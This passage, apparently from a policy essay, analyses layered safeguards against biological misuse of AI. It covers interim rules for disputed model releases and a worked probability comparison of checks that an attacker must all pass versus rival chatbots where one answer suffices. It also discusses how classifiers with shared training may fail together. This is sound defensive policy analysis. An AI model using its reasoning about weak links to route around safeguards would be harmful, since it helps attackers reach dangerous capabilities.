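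The decision-makers also need a rule for what happens while they argue. A company can later reverse a refusal, but nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so it makes sense to delay a disputed release until the dispute is settled. For a disputed request, a short deadline for a decision is better, with temporary access for an institution that has already passed its checks.

No higher authority can settle a dispute between countries. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted governments to harmonise their rules so that developers couldn't move to the most lenient country. But they thought countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation ahead of international uniformity. A company subject to two sets of rules would have to offer different models in different places or apply the stricter rules everywhere.

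### Are several boundaries safer than one?

Overlapping boundaries can push people towards the strictest rule if a user has to pass all of them, or towards the loosest if a user needs to pass only one. Suppose each of three checks stops 80% of attackers and 5% of legitimate scientists, and their mistakes are independent. If users have to pass all three, the checks together stop about 99% of attackers and 14% of scientists. If passing one is enough, they stop about 51% of attackers and almost no scientists.

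| Arrangement | Attackers stopped | Legitimate scientists stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 5% |
| Three checks, and the user must pass all of them | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Three rival models, and the user needs an answer from only one | 51.2% | about 0.01% |

In the second row, an attacker gets through only if all three checks fail, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But three checks also stop nearly three times as many scientists as one check does. In the third row, an attacker fails only if all three models refuse, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Scientists are rarely stopped, because if one model refuses, another nearly always answers.

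The same three boundaries can therefore be much safer than a single boundary or much weaker. An AI model, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller resemble the second row if an attacker needs all three. Claude, ChatGPT and a downloaded model are closer to the third row, because an attacker needs only one of them. Adding another chatbot with strict safeguards to that group does little good while a capable one with weak safeguards remains available.

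The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful. If three companies train their classifiers on the same government indicators, or test them with the same consultant's questions, the classifiers will probably miss the same things. Three checks in a row might then stop few more attackers than one. Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different facts, such as a person's questions, identity and attempted purchases.

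Shared approval could reduce the burden on scientists while keeping every check on attackers who lack approval. If a biosafety officer had already verified the vaccine group, the AI company and the DNA supplier could both rely on that approval instead of starting again. If the group had lied, they would repeat the officer's mistake, so the approval would need an expiry date and a way for any of the three to have it withdrawn.
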